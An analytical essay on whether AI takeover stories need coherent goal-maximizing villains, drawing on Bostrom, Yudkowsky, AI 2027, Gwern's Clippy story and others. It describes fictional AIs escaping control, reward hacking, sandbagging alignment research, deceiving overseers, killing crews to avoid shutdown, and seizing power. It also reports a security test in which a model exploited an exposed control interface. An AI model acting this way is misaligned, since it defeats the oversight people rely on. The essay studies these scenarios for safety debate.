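# Coherent maximizers and incoherent systems as the villains of AI takeover stories

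## What it means for an AI to have a coherent goal

A takeover story is a narrative, told as fiction or as a forecast, in which AI systems end up in control against human wishes. Their control may be military, or it may come through influence over people and institutions. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, allows for both in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Researchers, philosophers and novelists also tell such stories. In most of them, the villain is an AI that competently pursues a stable goal for as long as its plan takes. Critics doubt that more capable systems will behave like that. Others answer that an AI with muddled motives could still take over.

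Either a coherent maximizer or an incoherent system could cause the same disaster, such as a core meltdown at a nuclear power station where an AI controls the reactor.

Suppose an AI that runs a nuclear reactor has one aim, to carry a long calculation as far as possible. The calculation runs in a data centre next door, which has its own power supply. The engineers plan to replace the AI in the spring. For months the AI runs the reactor without a fault, because a good record keeps the engineers from looking closely. Then one night it suppresses a coolant alarm. The resulting accident makes the authorities evacuate everyone within thirty miles, including anyone who could turn the AI off.

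Suppose an AI running a reactor has aims that shift from hour to hour. In the morning it carefully balances the reactor's output, at noon it rewrites the maintenance schedule unasked, and in the evening it reads French poetry while the coolant alarm rings. The poetry example comes from *The Hot Mess of AI* by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), who expect future AI failures to look more like this than like a deliberate plot.

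The core melts in both versions, but only the calculating machine caused the meltdown as a step in a plan, with more steps to follow. The distracted machine has no next step and may be helping with the evacuation an hour later. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether a system like the distracted machine could ever get from an accident to a takeover.

### Utility functions and maximizers

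Talk of what an AI "wants" is shorthand for a pattern in what it does, and decision theory has an exact version of the pattern. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that better outcomes get higher numbers. A maximizer is a system that picks whichever action it expects to score highest on one utility function. Actions have uncertain results, so "expects" here means a weighted average. If U(o) is the number for outcome o, and P(o | a) is the probability that o follows from action a, then the expected utility of the action is

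EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

A maximizer prefers an even chance of an outcome worth 10 or one worth 0 to a guaranteed outcome worth 4, because the gamble has an expected value of 5.

An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps with other goals, such as money, energy or staying switched on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar instrumental ones. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Katja Grace (2022) imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would satisfy both, but they are rivals if either project might fail for lack of energy. Similar competition for resources is how an AI that only wants to make paperclips can become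 a villain. Grace points out that this reasoning does not hold for every utility function. An agent has much less reason to control everything if its utility function is easy to satisfy or covers only the near future.

No physical system is a maximizer in the strict sense, because none can do enough computation to find the best action in every situation. Grace therefore calls real goal-seeking systems, people included, "pseudo-agents", and places them on a rough spectrum. It starts with a thermostat, continues to a thermostat that also controls the windows, and extends much further to a system that buys research and builds a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees.

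A system can be very useful without being close to a coherent maximizer. Grace imagines a household robot made up of a vast number of if-then reflexes: if in the hallway, move north; if in the kitchen with hands down, raise them. It might tidy a house reliably for years. It would not look for strange new ways to tidy, and nothing in it would push it to become more like a maximizer.

### Three senses of coherence

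Coherence is the degree to which a system's behaviour fits one consistent set of goals. The word can refer to any of three properties, and a system can have one without the others.

Preference coherence means that a system's choices fit a single ranking of outcomes. Grace describes an entity that prefers apples to bananas, rates bananas and oranges equal, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. No utility function can describe these preferences, because preferred fruits must get higher numbers and equally rated fruits the same number, so apples would need a higher number than themselves.

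Goal stability means keeping the same goal over a long task or a long time. AI coding agents often lose it. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, describes a session in which Anthropic's model Claude was asked to build a software feature. Requirements piled up along the way and threw it off, and late in the session it was working on something that did not solve the problem. The post's diagnosis is that the model's values are intact but the original instruction has faded from its working context. This is a guess, but it could be tested by repeating the instruction just before the decision and seeing whether the model corrects itself.

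Run-to-run consistency means doing the same thing each time someone repeats a task. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can produce many answers. Hägele and colleagues put most of their questions to each model at least thirty times. They defined a model's error-incoherence as the share of its total error that varied between attempts rather than repeating in the same direction.

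A chess program has two of these properties and often lacks the third. It scores every position and plays toward higher scores, so its preferences contain no cycle. It also plays for checkmate from the first move to the last. However, many programs pick their openings at random, and a program that searches on several processors may choose different moves in the same position because of timing differences. Its moves vary from run to run, but it still beats nearly every human opponent each time.

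Suppose a gifted but forgetful employee makes choices that fit together at any given moment, and gives the same excellent answer when a colleague brings her the same problem on two different mornings. By Thursday, though, she has forgotten what the project was for. She would be very bad at carrying out a conspiracy, which requires stable goals above all. A chess program may play unpredictably, but this doesn't help its opponents, because its moves still aim at winning. So evidence that an AI behaves differently on each attempt is little reassurance unless its goals vary as well as its methods.

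Consistency between runs matters more when many copies of a system work at once, and Amodei expects powerful AI to run as millions of instances. Copies that shared a wrong goal would have a reason to cooperate, whereas copies that each erred differently would get in one another's way.

Much of the quarrel over *The Hot Mess of AI* came from confusion between these senses. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), the LessWrong user RobertM objected that the paper moved between a technical and an everyday meaning of "incoherence". One of the authors replied in the comments that the word had caused confusion, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had studied. They had not studied how few errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single transcript resemble one another. They later revised the paper and their blog post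 to say so.

The trouble goes back to the 2023 essay that the paper grew out of, by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher and one of the paper's authors. He called humans a "hot mess", meaning intelligent but inconsistent and self-undermining, and asked raters to judge, in one question, whether an entity optimizes a fixed utility function, has self-consistent goals, and avoids undermining itself. A commenter on RobertM's post observed that an agent can want many unrelated things and still have no parts that work against each other. The commenter's example of the opposite is a person who repeatedly makes and abandons the same commitment.

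### Alignment, competence and the number of goals

An AI is aligned when it pursues the goals its makers and users intended. Coherence, in any of the three senses, is a separate matter. One system could pursue a cure for malaria and another the spread of malaria, both with perfect preference coherence and goal stability. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is a related claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Misalignment does not require coherence. Sohl-Dickstein distinguishes an AI that narrowly pursues the wrong goal from one whose actions serve no consistent goal, and he counts both as misaligned.

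Coherence is also different from competence. RobertM pointed out that a broken model that gave the same answer to every question would count as extremely coherent under the definition in *The Hot Mess of AI*, and one of the paper's authors agreed. Conversely, an incoherent system can still get a great deal done. Sohl-Dickstein's rule of thumb is that the capability an entity brings to an objective is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A hypothetical system with capability 10 that applies 90% of it coherently would bring 9 to the task, while one with capability 100 that applies only 30% coherently would bring 30. Sohl-Dickstein accepts that effectiveness may therefore rise with intelligence even while coherence falls.

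The most troublesome distinction is between being coherent and having only one goal. Amodei complains that the pessimists assume an AI "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of those pessimists, replied in a post that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Yudkowsky wrote that the number of things a superintelligence wants makes no difference. It could score an outcome at 2 points for each paperclip, 3 for each staple and 1,000 for each giant mechanical clock, with a hundred other terms that level off at different rates, and it would still choose by the total score. It would readily give up four hundred paperclips for one clock, and it would want energy and raw materials for all of its projects.

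The reply is correct about preference coherence, since a maximizer must be coherent but does not need a single goal or a narrow one. But it does not address a further claim of Amodei's. He reports that language models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations, or personas, from the text they learn from, and that later training probably selects among these personas more than it instils a new goal. A persona is a character that a model can act out, and characters do not usually have fixed rates of exchange between the things they care about. If Amodei is right, the obstacle to calling such a system a maximizer is that its wants may not add up to one total, however few of them there are.

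### What the dispute is about

Sohl-Dickstein sets out the standard argument for catastrophe in four steps. People build machines as intelligent as the smartest humans. Then they, or the machines, build far more intelligent ones. Those machines are extremely effective at achieving whatever goal they have. If the goal is even slightly wrong, they take extreme measures such as overthrowing human civilization, because such measures are useful on the way to many goals. The dispute is about the third step, where intelligence turns into the steady and effective pursuit of something. There are three main views of it:

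- Capable AI will be coherent: Mowshowitz, for one, expects the psychological complexity of today's models to fall away as their limitations do, until a sufficiently advanced AI will "effectively act optimally".
- Smarter systems are less coherent: on Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess theory, inconsistency and self-sabotage tend to grow with intelligence, so that AI failures will resemble industrial accidents.
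- A messy AI can still take over: Amodei rejects the single-minded villain, but he expects some fraction of the strange behaviours of AI systems to be focused and persistent, and some fraction to be destructive, and he thinks that is enough for existential danger.

An AI might be less coherent than a person, in every sense of the word, and still be capable enough to take control from people. Refuting the view that capable AI will be coherent therefore does not show that takeover is unlikely.

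The coherence theorems are mathematical results about preference coherence, and they concern agents whose choices break certain rules of consistency. The usual illustration is the money pump, a series of trades in which the agent finds each trade acceptable but is certain to end up worse off. Grace grants that the theorems point to some pressure on an agent to become more like a maximizer, but the pressure has a finite strength, and how fast it would act on a given system is an empirical question.

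Measuring coherence in actual AI systems requires a separate test for each sense of the word, since how much a model's answers to an exam question vary reveals little about whether an agent will pursue the same goal for a month.

Grace notes that if a utility maximizer would bring disaster and a rock would not, the danger must begin at some level of goal-directedness in between, and nobody has established where. That level probably depends on the plot. The calculating machine at the power station needed months of goal stability and a good deal of deceit, while a takeover in which people hand over one institution after another might need less of both.

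Storytellers may make the villain coherent because it makes the story easier to tell. Yudkowsky says that he and his colleagues talked about a superintelligence with one want because the mechanics are easier to explain that way. Amodei warns that people who do not build AI systems every day underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" turn out wrong. Sohl-Dickstein thinks the standard scenario is more popular than it is plausible. Giving the villain a single want is a harmless simplification if the plot would work as well with a hundred. The villain's patience, perfect memory for its own purpose and freedom from self-sabotage are harder to excuse, because the plot usually depends on them.

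## What goals the best-known takeover stories give their AI

Nick Bostrom described the paperclip maximizer, the most famous AI villain, in his 2003 essay *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He used it to show what could happen if well-meaning programmers made a mistake in designing a machine's goals. The machine is a superintelligence "whose top goal is the manufacturing of paperclips", and it turns the Earth into paperclip factories before expanding into space. Its single goal never changes, and it pursues that goal without error.

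In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also considers an AI with the much more modest goal of making exactly one million paperclips. Suppose its utility function gives 1 to any outcome with exactly a million paperclips and 0 to every other outcome. The expected utility of an action is then the probability that it leaves exactly a million. If the AI is 99.9999% sure of its count, counting again with a better instrument might make it 99.99999% sure. The utility function doesn't penalize using up the Earth to build better instruments, even for such a tiny gain, so the AI never has a reason to stop. The disaster comes from how strictly the AI maximizes, so an easily satisfied goal is only reassuring if the AI will settle for being sure enough.

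### Clippy and Sable

The plot of Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) depends on similar arithmetic. A researcher at the fictional company MoogleBook starts a routine training run and leaves it going overnight. The run breeds neural networks on a huge range of tasks and selects those that collect the most reward, the score that a training program computes for each attempt. During the night one network, HQU, works out that it is an agent in a world, and that the reward is software on computers much like its own.

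HQU then reads an old web page about an evil AI named Clippy, which wants to make paperclips. HQU has learned to predict text, so it is very good at playing characters, and it notices that Clippy's circumstances match its own. It puts the chance that it is Clippy at about 0.001%, but it imagines what Clippy would do, which is to seize the computers that compute the reward, set the reward far higher, and take over the world so that nobody could interrupt them. Suppose an ordinary night's work earns 100 points and the seizure would earn a trillion. Then 0.001% of a trillion is ten million, so a strict maximizer acts as Clippy would despite the low probability. HQU begins to favour the actions Clippy would take, such as learning to hack, and treats its own behaviour as evidence that it is Clippy, which raises the probability to 0.1% and then higher. When HQU finally breaks into a badly written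 website and copies itself out, it concludes that it is Clippy.

HQU, however, wants reward, not paperclips. It knows that people would call its plan "reward hacking" and doesn't care, because, as Branwen puts it, "The reward is the reward." The AI is confused about its identity and takes its plan from Clippy, a character it has read about, but it keeps to the plan because it consistently wants reward. A network that was equally good at role-play but lacked that fixed goal might have played Clippy while reading one web page and stopped when it reached the next.

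The AI is also almost perfectly competent. Within about a week it has stolen a fortune in cryptocurrency, used faked video calls to rent computing power, and taken over a billion devices through a flaw in the Linux operating system. It has also destroyed a government AI that had noticed it, and trained a far more capable successor. Its one mistake in Branwen's story is to hurry because it cannot tell whether its makers have noticed the escape. The researcher is asleep, and a patient approach would have had better odds.

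By the weekend there are many copies of Clippy, which later train a successor from scratch. Branwen doesn't explain why the copies and the successor all work together as if they had a single goal. If each copy wants a high reward for itself, it isn't obvious why it would care about the others' rewards. The plot works only if every copy wants the same thing and keeps wanting it.

In Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a fictional company called Galvanic trains the villain, Sable, to solve hard problems, and Sable ends up with wants that nobody at Galvanic chose. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody could predict such wants in detail, so they leave Sable's mostly unspecified. Sable hides its intentions, escapes the company's control, gains resources and influence, and releases an engineered disease that makes people more dependent on AI.

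Leaving Sable's wants unspecified fits Yudkowsky's view that the number of wants makes no difference. Their stability does matter, because if they had changed halfway through the campaign, Sable's concealment and gathering of resources would not have been preparation for any particular goal.

### The mixed motives of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, is a month-by-month forecast written as a story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of models, each of which helps to build the next. The story has two endings, one in which OpenBrain races ahead and humanity dies, and one in which it slows down and people stay in charge. The AIs' motives change considerably over the course of the story.

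Agent-1 resembles a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. Agent-2 is mostly aligned, but large organizations of its copies work badly. Agent-3 is misaligned but isn't plotting against anyone. Training has left it with a distorted version of the "Spec", OpenBrain's written goals and rules. For instance, it might reason that lying is acceptable when a task requires it, because its makers want it to be helpful and harmless as well as honest. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe it as "trying to do what looks good to OpenBrain". It rarely thinks about the long term, and it does most of what people tell it. It contributes to the disaster mainly by supervising its successor carelessly.

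Agent-4, the scheming AI in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al.), has "a complicated mess of different “drives” balanced against each other" rather than a single goal. The scenario summarizes these as continuing to do AI research, growing in knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown. Some of the drives are mundane, such as writing code that works or using computing power efficiently. Agent-4 has almost no concern for what humans want.

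AI 2027 explains where the dangerous drives come from. Training teaches a model to gather information and resources, and to impress people, because these help with nearly every task. At first the model pursues them to be a better assistant. But reasoning about how they serve that goal uses computation and sometimes gets in the way, so training makes this reasoning rarer until it almost never happens. The model then wants information and resources for their own sake. In the story this begins with Agent-3 and goes much further in Agent-4, whose training is longer and more intense.

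So far this villain has many goals, which have drifted during training. But the plot needs a conspirator, and Kokotajlo and colleagues give that role to the collective of 300,000 Agent-4 copies. No single copy minds being shut down, because that happens all the time in ordinary research. The collective does mind because, as with human organizations, survival helps with everything else it wants, and groups that don't seek survival tend to lose out to groups that do. OpenBrain's staff get used to saying "Agent-4 thinks that" about the whole population. From then on the story mostly does the same, and "Agent-4" has a plan, keeps secrets and grows more cautious after a scare.

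Agent-4 plans to sandbag, or deliberately do poor work, on the small part of alignment research that might expose it. Meanwhile, it tries to design Agent-5 to be loyal to Agent-4. Agent-3 then finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some alignment tasks, as if the copies had been deliberately doing them badly.

The two endings of *AI 2027* diverge when a committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, with a six-to-four result in each. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain locks the memory bank that the copies share, so they have to write to one another in English on Slack. Researchers then isolate frozen versions of the model from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and ask each the same questions. The versions still agree on the simplest lie, that their techniques are too complicated for humans to understand, but they contradict one another when pressed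 for details, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. In the terms used earlier, the conspiracy had enough goal stability, since every version had the same motive, but too little run-to-run consistency for the versions to coordinate their answers without communicating.

In the race ending of AI 2027, the memory bank stays open, and Agent-4's conflicting goals become a problem for Agent-4 itself. To build a loyal successor, it has to know what it wants, but it has "a sprawling collection of conflicting heuristics" and cannot tell which of its preferences are its real goals and which are urges it would rather not have. It puts off the question by having Agent-5 "built around one goal: make the world safe for Agent-4", with the details to be settled later.

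Agent-5 is the familiar coherent villain. Agent-4 was incoherent, but Agent-5 runs on circuits that Agent-4 has untangled and largely rewritten as readable code, and it acts with "ruthless efficiency and strategic focus". It wins the oversight committee's trust, becomes an adviser to most senior officials, and persuades the American military that China is building terrible weapons, while the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about America. It could probably stage a coup early on, but it waits because it cares much more about succeeding than about speed.

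This ending assumes a lot of goal stability, which is easy to miss. Agent-5 thinks so fast that a century passes inside its collective in the first half of 2028, long enough, Kokotajlo and colleagues remark, for institutions to rise and fall and new ideologies to spread. Yet Agent-5 ends the century with the purpose it started with. Presumably its rewritten circuits keep that purpose stable, though Kokotajlo and colleagues say little about this. The later bargain between the American and Chinese AIs also requires stable goals, because it is only worth making if each side expects to want the same thing afterwards. Their goals differ somewhat, so they design a joint successor, Consensus-1, that serves both.

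In 2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. It then builds a world that reflects Agent-4's muddled drives, with data centres and laboratories doing impressive research and bioengineered humanlike creatures who sit in office-like rooms all day, excitedly approving of the results. A paperclip maximizer would have no use for these creatures. Although the mixture of drives shapes the world after the takeover, the system that takes over has one goal.

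### How likely the forecasters thought these goals were

The motives in *AI 2027* were one guess among many. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), the story's supplement on motives, sorts the possible goals of Agent-3 into six kinds and adds two ways in which goals can combine. In a weighted mixture, the AI cares about several goals at once and trades them off, as a person might give a tenth of their income to charity and spend the rest on their family. In an if-else mixture, the AI pursues one goal in some circumstances and a different goal in others, without trading them off.

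Kokotajlo describes an experiment that shows how an if-else goal can arise. Researchers trained a tiny neural network to find cheese in a maze, and during training the cheese was always somewhere in the top right. When they moved it elsewhere, the network went past it to the top right. It had apparently learned to go to that corner and look for cheese only once it was there. Throughout training, this behaviour earned as much reward as seeking the cheese from the start would have.

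Three of the forecasters then estimated how likely each possibility was to feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour. The figures can add up to more than 100% because several possibilities can be true at once.

| Possible feature of Agent-3's goals | Daniel Kokotajlo | Thomas Larsen | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the written specification says | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
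| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward itself | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Stand-ins for reward, or instrumental goals wanted for their own sake | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| An if-else mixture | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| A weighted mixture | 40% | 90% | 80% |

HQU's motive in Branwen's story fits the reward category, to which Larsen gave 5% and Kokotajlo 50%. Agent-4's drives, which are "balanced against each other", sound like a weighted mixture. Kokotajlo thought an if-else mixture was twice as likely as a weighted one, and none of the three forecasters thought it was less likely. These estimates are for Agent-3, and Agent-4's heavier training might have changed the odds, so the story doesn't contradict them, though the type of mixture matters to the plot.

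Kokotajlo's example of an if-else agent is a company that maximizes profit unless there is a visible disaster nearby, in which case it turns to relief work. The company doesn't prepare for disasters elsewhere, as it would if it always weighed relief against profit. An agent like this would be an unreliable conspirator. If Agent-4 sabotaged research on most days but told the truth whenever a human asked a sufficiently direct question, somebody would probably ask one of its 300,000 copies such a question. An agent with a weighted mixture of goals would be much more reliable, because it would resolve the same trade-off the same way in every situation.

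Kokotajlo adds that an agent's goals may be "only stable & coherent in some normal range". He thinks some very capable AIs may follow consistent goals in situations like those in their training but behave unpredictably, though still very competently, in situations unlike any they have met, and that this is arguably true of most people too. Ruling the world is about as far from an AI's training as possible. Yet Agent-5's goals stay the same as it moves from office politics to military strategy to directing whole zones of new factories, so the race ending assumes either that its normal range is very wide or that it somehow no longer has this limit.

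In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the team had forced itself to name one specific set of goals, and chose to have the AIs adopt instrumental goals as ends in themselves. From memory, he said they had given that guess maybe a 10% or 20% chance. Naming a specific goal is a fair way to write a forecast, since a story without one would be hard to check. Given those odds, though, a reader who finds Agent-4's motives implausible has not found much fault with the forecast as a whole.

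Even the word "goals" may be too definite. In a comment on an earlier draft, *What goals will AIs have?*, Kokotajlo said that he should perhaps have written about traits, principles or virtues instead. An AI can have the trait of refusing to lie without trying to bring about any particular state of the world.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the original story, which had a single dominant American company, by placing two fictional rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only one month behind OpenBrain. It also revisits the slowdown ending, in which OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. A reader on LessWrong praised the scenario for exploring the assumption that Agent-4 resists. The rivalry makes the question of unity harder, because an AI in this setting has to deal with other companies' AIs as well as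 its makers, and it can't assume that they want what it wants.

### Stories without a single schemer

HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is probably the best-known fictional AI that goes wrong because its goals are incompatible. Stanley Kubrick's film never quite explains why HAL turns on the crew, but Arthur C. Clarke's novel, published the same year, does. HAL exists to give accurate information but has orders to hide the mission's purpose from the two astronauts who are awake, which Clarke describes as "the conflict between truth, and concealment of truth". Under the strain, HAL reports a fault in the unit that keeps the antenna pointed at Earth. When the unit turns out to be working, the astronauts consider disconnecting HAL, and it starts killing the crew to protect itself and the mission.

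HAL must be honest and keep a secret, and it has no way to weigh one demand against the other. A maximizer would have avoided this crisis by assigning a value to each and choosing the option with the higher total. The conflict makes HAL dangerous and also exposes it, since the false report is the astronauts' first warning. David Bowman survives and disconnects HAL. HAL controls only one spaceship, and only for a short time, so this is a takeover story only on a small scale. It still shows clearly how contradictory orders can produce deaths without anything like a stable plan to seize power.

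The first half of alignment researcher Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) has no villain. Christiano wrote that a powerful, malicious AI taking its creators by surprise is probably not how things will go wrong. He suggested that machine learning will instead make people much better at getting "what we can measure". It is easier to train an AI to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true, and easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime. Companies and governments hand more and more decisions to systems that pursue such narrow targets well, though none has the goal of taking control. The measurements keep improving while people gradually lose the ability to notice what has gone wrong or to change course.

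The second half of the essay does have AIs that seek power, but there are many of them and they don't start with a common plan. Christiano argues that training may produce "greedy" patterns of behaviour that try to expand their own influence. Training searches through many possible ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. An AI that wants influence will score well, because pleasing the people in charge is a good way to get influence while they are in charge. Such patterns are hard to remove, since the AI will also try to pass any tests that might catch them. There need not be a dramatic event until a shock such as a war, a serious cyberattack or a natural disaster. Then some systems misbehave, their failures set off others, and people can't recover control.

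The measured-targets version works even if the AIs forget everything between tasks, because companies and governments keep pursuing the targets. In the influence-seeking version, each AI must behave well for as long as people can still correct it, then stop behaving well once they can't. That requires fairly stable goals, though not a campaign as elaborate as Agent-5's.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues took the story without a villain further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures have looked after people partly because people could vote or shop elsewhere, but also because these systems could not run without them. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. As AI takes over the work, this need disappears, and so does much of the reason for institutions to serve human interests. Where institutions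 already have incentives to produce outcomes people don't want, the paper warns, "AIs may optimize for those outcomes more aggressively".

In the gradual disempowerment story, every AI could be doing exactly what its employer asked, and none needs a goal that lasts beyond its current job. But the AIs do need to be good at their work, so one that kept drifting off task would be an obstacle to gradual disempowerment too, if only because nobody would hire it to run a ministry.

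The table lists, for each work, the turn in the plot that depends on the AI's goals being as they are.

| Work | Date | Number of goals | Do they stay fixed? | Plot turn that depends on this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's paperclip maximizer | 2003, 2014 | One | Yes | The AI goes on after any sensible stopping point, until the Earth is used up |
| Clarke's HAL 9000 | 1968 | Two that conflict | Yes, but HAL cannot satisfy both | HAL reports a false fault, which starts the killing and warns the crew |
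| Christiano, measured targets | 2019 | Many narrow ones, spread over many systems | They need not | People hand over decisions because the measured results keep improving |
| Christiano, influence-seekers | 2019 | Influence, sought by many separate systems | Long enough to outlast human oversight | Systems behave well until a crisis, then fail together |
| Branwen's Clippy story | 2022 | One, reward | Yes, although the AI's idea of who it is changes | A tiny chance of a huge reward persuades the AI to escape |
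| Kulveit and colleagues | 2025 | No particular goals | They need not | Institutions stop needing people |
| *AI 2027*, Agent-4 | 2025 | Many drives | They drift in training, then hold | Copies share a conspiracy, and contradict each other once isolated |
| *AI 2027*, Agent-5 | 2025 | One | Yes, through a century of its own time | The AI passes up a risky early coup and builds its influence slowly |
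| Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable | 2025 | Left open | Yes | The AI hides its aims from its makers and keeps preparing after it escapes |

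## The case that capable AI will pursue its goals coherently

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument that capable AI will be coherent. He claimed that nearly all machines able to inspect and improve themselves would try to become more rational, whatever their makers built them to do. His reason was that an agent with conflicting aims wastes energy, time and materials undoing its own work, so resolving the conflict helps with almost anything it wants. The money pump is a formal version of the same argument.

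Suppose an AI runs a warehouse. At night it moves crates to the doors so that lorries can load quickly, and in the morning it moves them back so that people can get through. It pays for electricity to move them both ways, and the lorries still wait. It would do better at both jobs if it always kept forty crates by the doors.

Similar pressure can come from outside the AI. Training makes a coding agent less likely to write a fix and then delete it, because doing so earns no reward. Buyers prefer systems that finish what they start. Mowshowitz adds that, by default, some copies of an AI will inevitably become misaligned in ways that make them fitter. But these pressures act on particular kinds of work. A firm that buys an AI to balance its books has no reason to care whether the AI's other preferences fit into one ranking.

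Some people hope that developers will build a superintelligence that doesn't try very hard. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* argues that training is already producing models that do try hard, and quotes an AI developer's account of a security test. The model had to break into a program and read a secret file, but the program wouldn't start. The model found a control interface that a misconfiguration had left open on the machine running the test. It tried to repair the program, failed, and then started a new copy with an instruction to print the secret. This is good evidence that models will look for ways around obstacles within a single task, but much weaker evidence that their goals are stable, since a model this persistent for an hour could still lose track of its purpose over a month.

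### Why an agent would protect its goals

The self-modification argument is about goal stability. Arbital's *AI alignment*, an online encyclopedia entry, illustrates it with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses the pill because he knows that more people would die if he took it, and he judges that outcome by his current values. For the same reason, a paperclip maximizer would refuse an edit that removed its interest in paperclips. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books and would go to great lengths to stop an arsonist from altering it to enjoy burning them. Bostrom calls this kind of self-protection goal-content integrity and lists it among the instrumental goals that most intelligent agents would share.

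Omohundro allowed for exceptions. For instance, an agent might give itself a desire for revenge, and let its rivals see that change, to make its threats believable.

Gandhi's values are already consistent, so the pill example doesn't show what an agent with conflicting goals would do. The distracted AI at the nuclear reactor has one aim in the morning and another in the evening. If it could edit itself, it would have a reason to delete the evening aim in the morning, and the morning aim in the evening. Whichever deletion happened first would leave it with one stable goal. Self-modification could therefore turn an incoherent agent into a single-minded one quite suddenly. However, the AI would have to foresee that its aim was going to change, know how to prevent this, and finish the job before its attention wandered, so it could not have been very distracted to begin with.

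### Many wants and one total

A small calculation shows why Yudkowsky told Amodei that the number of things an AI wants makes no difference. Suppose an AI controls 1,000 units of material, and each unit can become one paperclip, become one staple, or stay as farmland for people. The AI's utility function gives 2 points for each of the first 100 paperclips and nothing for any more, and 1 point for each staple, without limit.

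| Paperclips | Staples | Units left for people | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 800 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 900 | 0 | 1,100 |

The AI makes 100 paperclips, because each is worth more than a staple, and then makes staples until the material runs out, leaving nothing for people. It has no grudge against them, but every unit of material it left as farmland would lower its score by one point. Adding more goals of this kind would divide the material differently but still leave nothing for people.

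In Yudkowsky's example, the terms level off at different rates. A commenter on Mowshowitz's essay pointed out that almost everything then goes to whichever term levels off most slowly. With a million units instead of a thousand, the AI would make 100 paperclips and 999,900 staples. The commenter concluded that such an AI would behave monomaniacally however many things it wanted. On this view, Amodei described the pessimists' AI accurately but was wrong to call its single-mindedness a hidden assumption, because they had argued for it.

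The result would change if the list included the right want. If the AI also got 5 points for each of the first 50 units it left as farmland, it would leave exactly 50, and some people would survive. Yudkowsky answers that a collection of wants that nobody controls has practically no chance of including the right one, whether it has ten or a thousand. *Losing the Future*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that a particular feature of life will probably last into the distant future only if something actively wants it there. An AI that kept people because they were useful would eventually find something more useful, since human neurons, for example, are not the fastest possible computers.

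Language models learn from human writing, so they might be much more likely than a random process to end up caring about people. Yudkowsky compares them to monkeys who type using the letter patterns of English. These monkeys are far more likely to produce Shakespeare than monkeys hitting keys at random, but they still won't produce it. How well the comparison holds depends on how specific the outcome has to be. A future that most people would choose may be as unlikely to arise by accident as a Shakespeare play. An AI is much more likely to end up with a crude preference for having living people around, but it might then keep them in conditions nobody would choose.

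The example also assumes a system that already maximizes. In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky allows the machine to overlook better actions, so it doesn't need unlimited intelligence, but it must score every action it evaluates by the same rule. An AI that answers email and makes staples only when a memo mentions them would never fill the farmland with staples. The calculation also gives the AI control of all the material from the start, but a takeover story has to explain how the AI got that control.

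Yudkowsky's reply therefore refutes the idea that having many goals makes an AI safer. Amodei's other point, that real systems may not combine their goals into a single total, needs a separate answer.

### Byrnes's argument from impressive feats

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that, unless somebody invents new safety techniques, an artificial superintelligence (ASI) will lie, cheat and steal whenever doing so benefits it, and will not care whether anyone lives or dies. Byrnes works on the safety of AI that would learn in roughly the way he thinks brains do, and he wrote the post as a conversation with a fictional optimist.

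He agrees with the optimist that it would be strange to expect this of an object chosen at random, since most objects are more like clods of dirt, but people don't choose AIs at random. They will want AIs that can found and run innovative companies for years, or invent new fields of science. Random actions would practically never achieve such things, so an AI that does achieve them must have some way of finding the actions that work.

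Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. The first is consequentialism, which here means that the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them. Programs do this by planning, where they predict the results of possible actions, and by reinforcement learning, where they try actions and repeat those that earned reward. The second is imitation, where the AI learns to predict what a skilled person would do and then does it.

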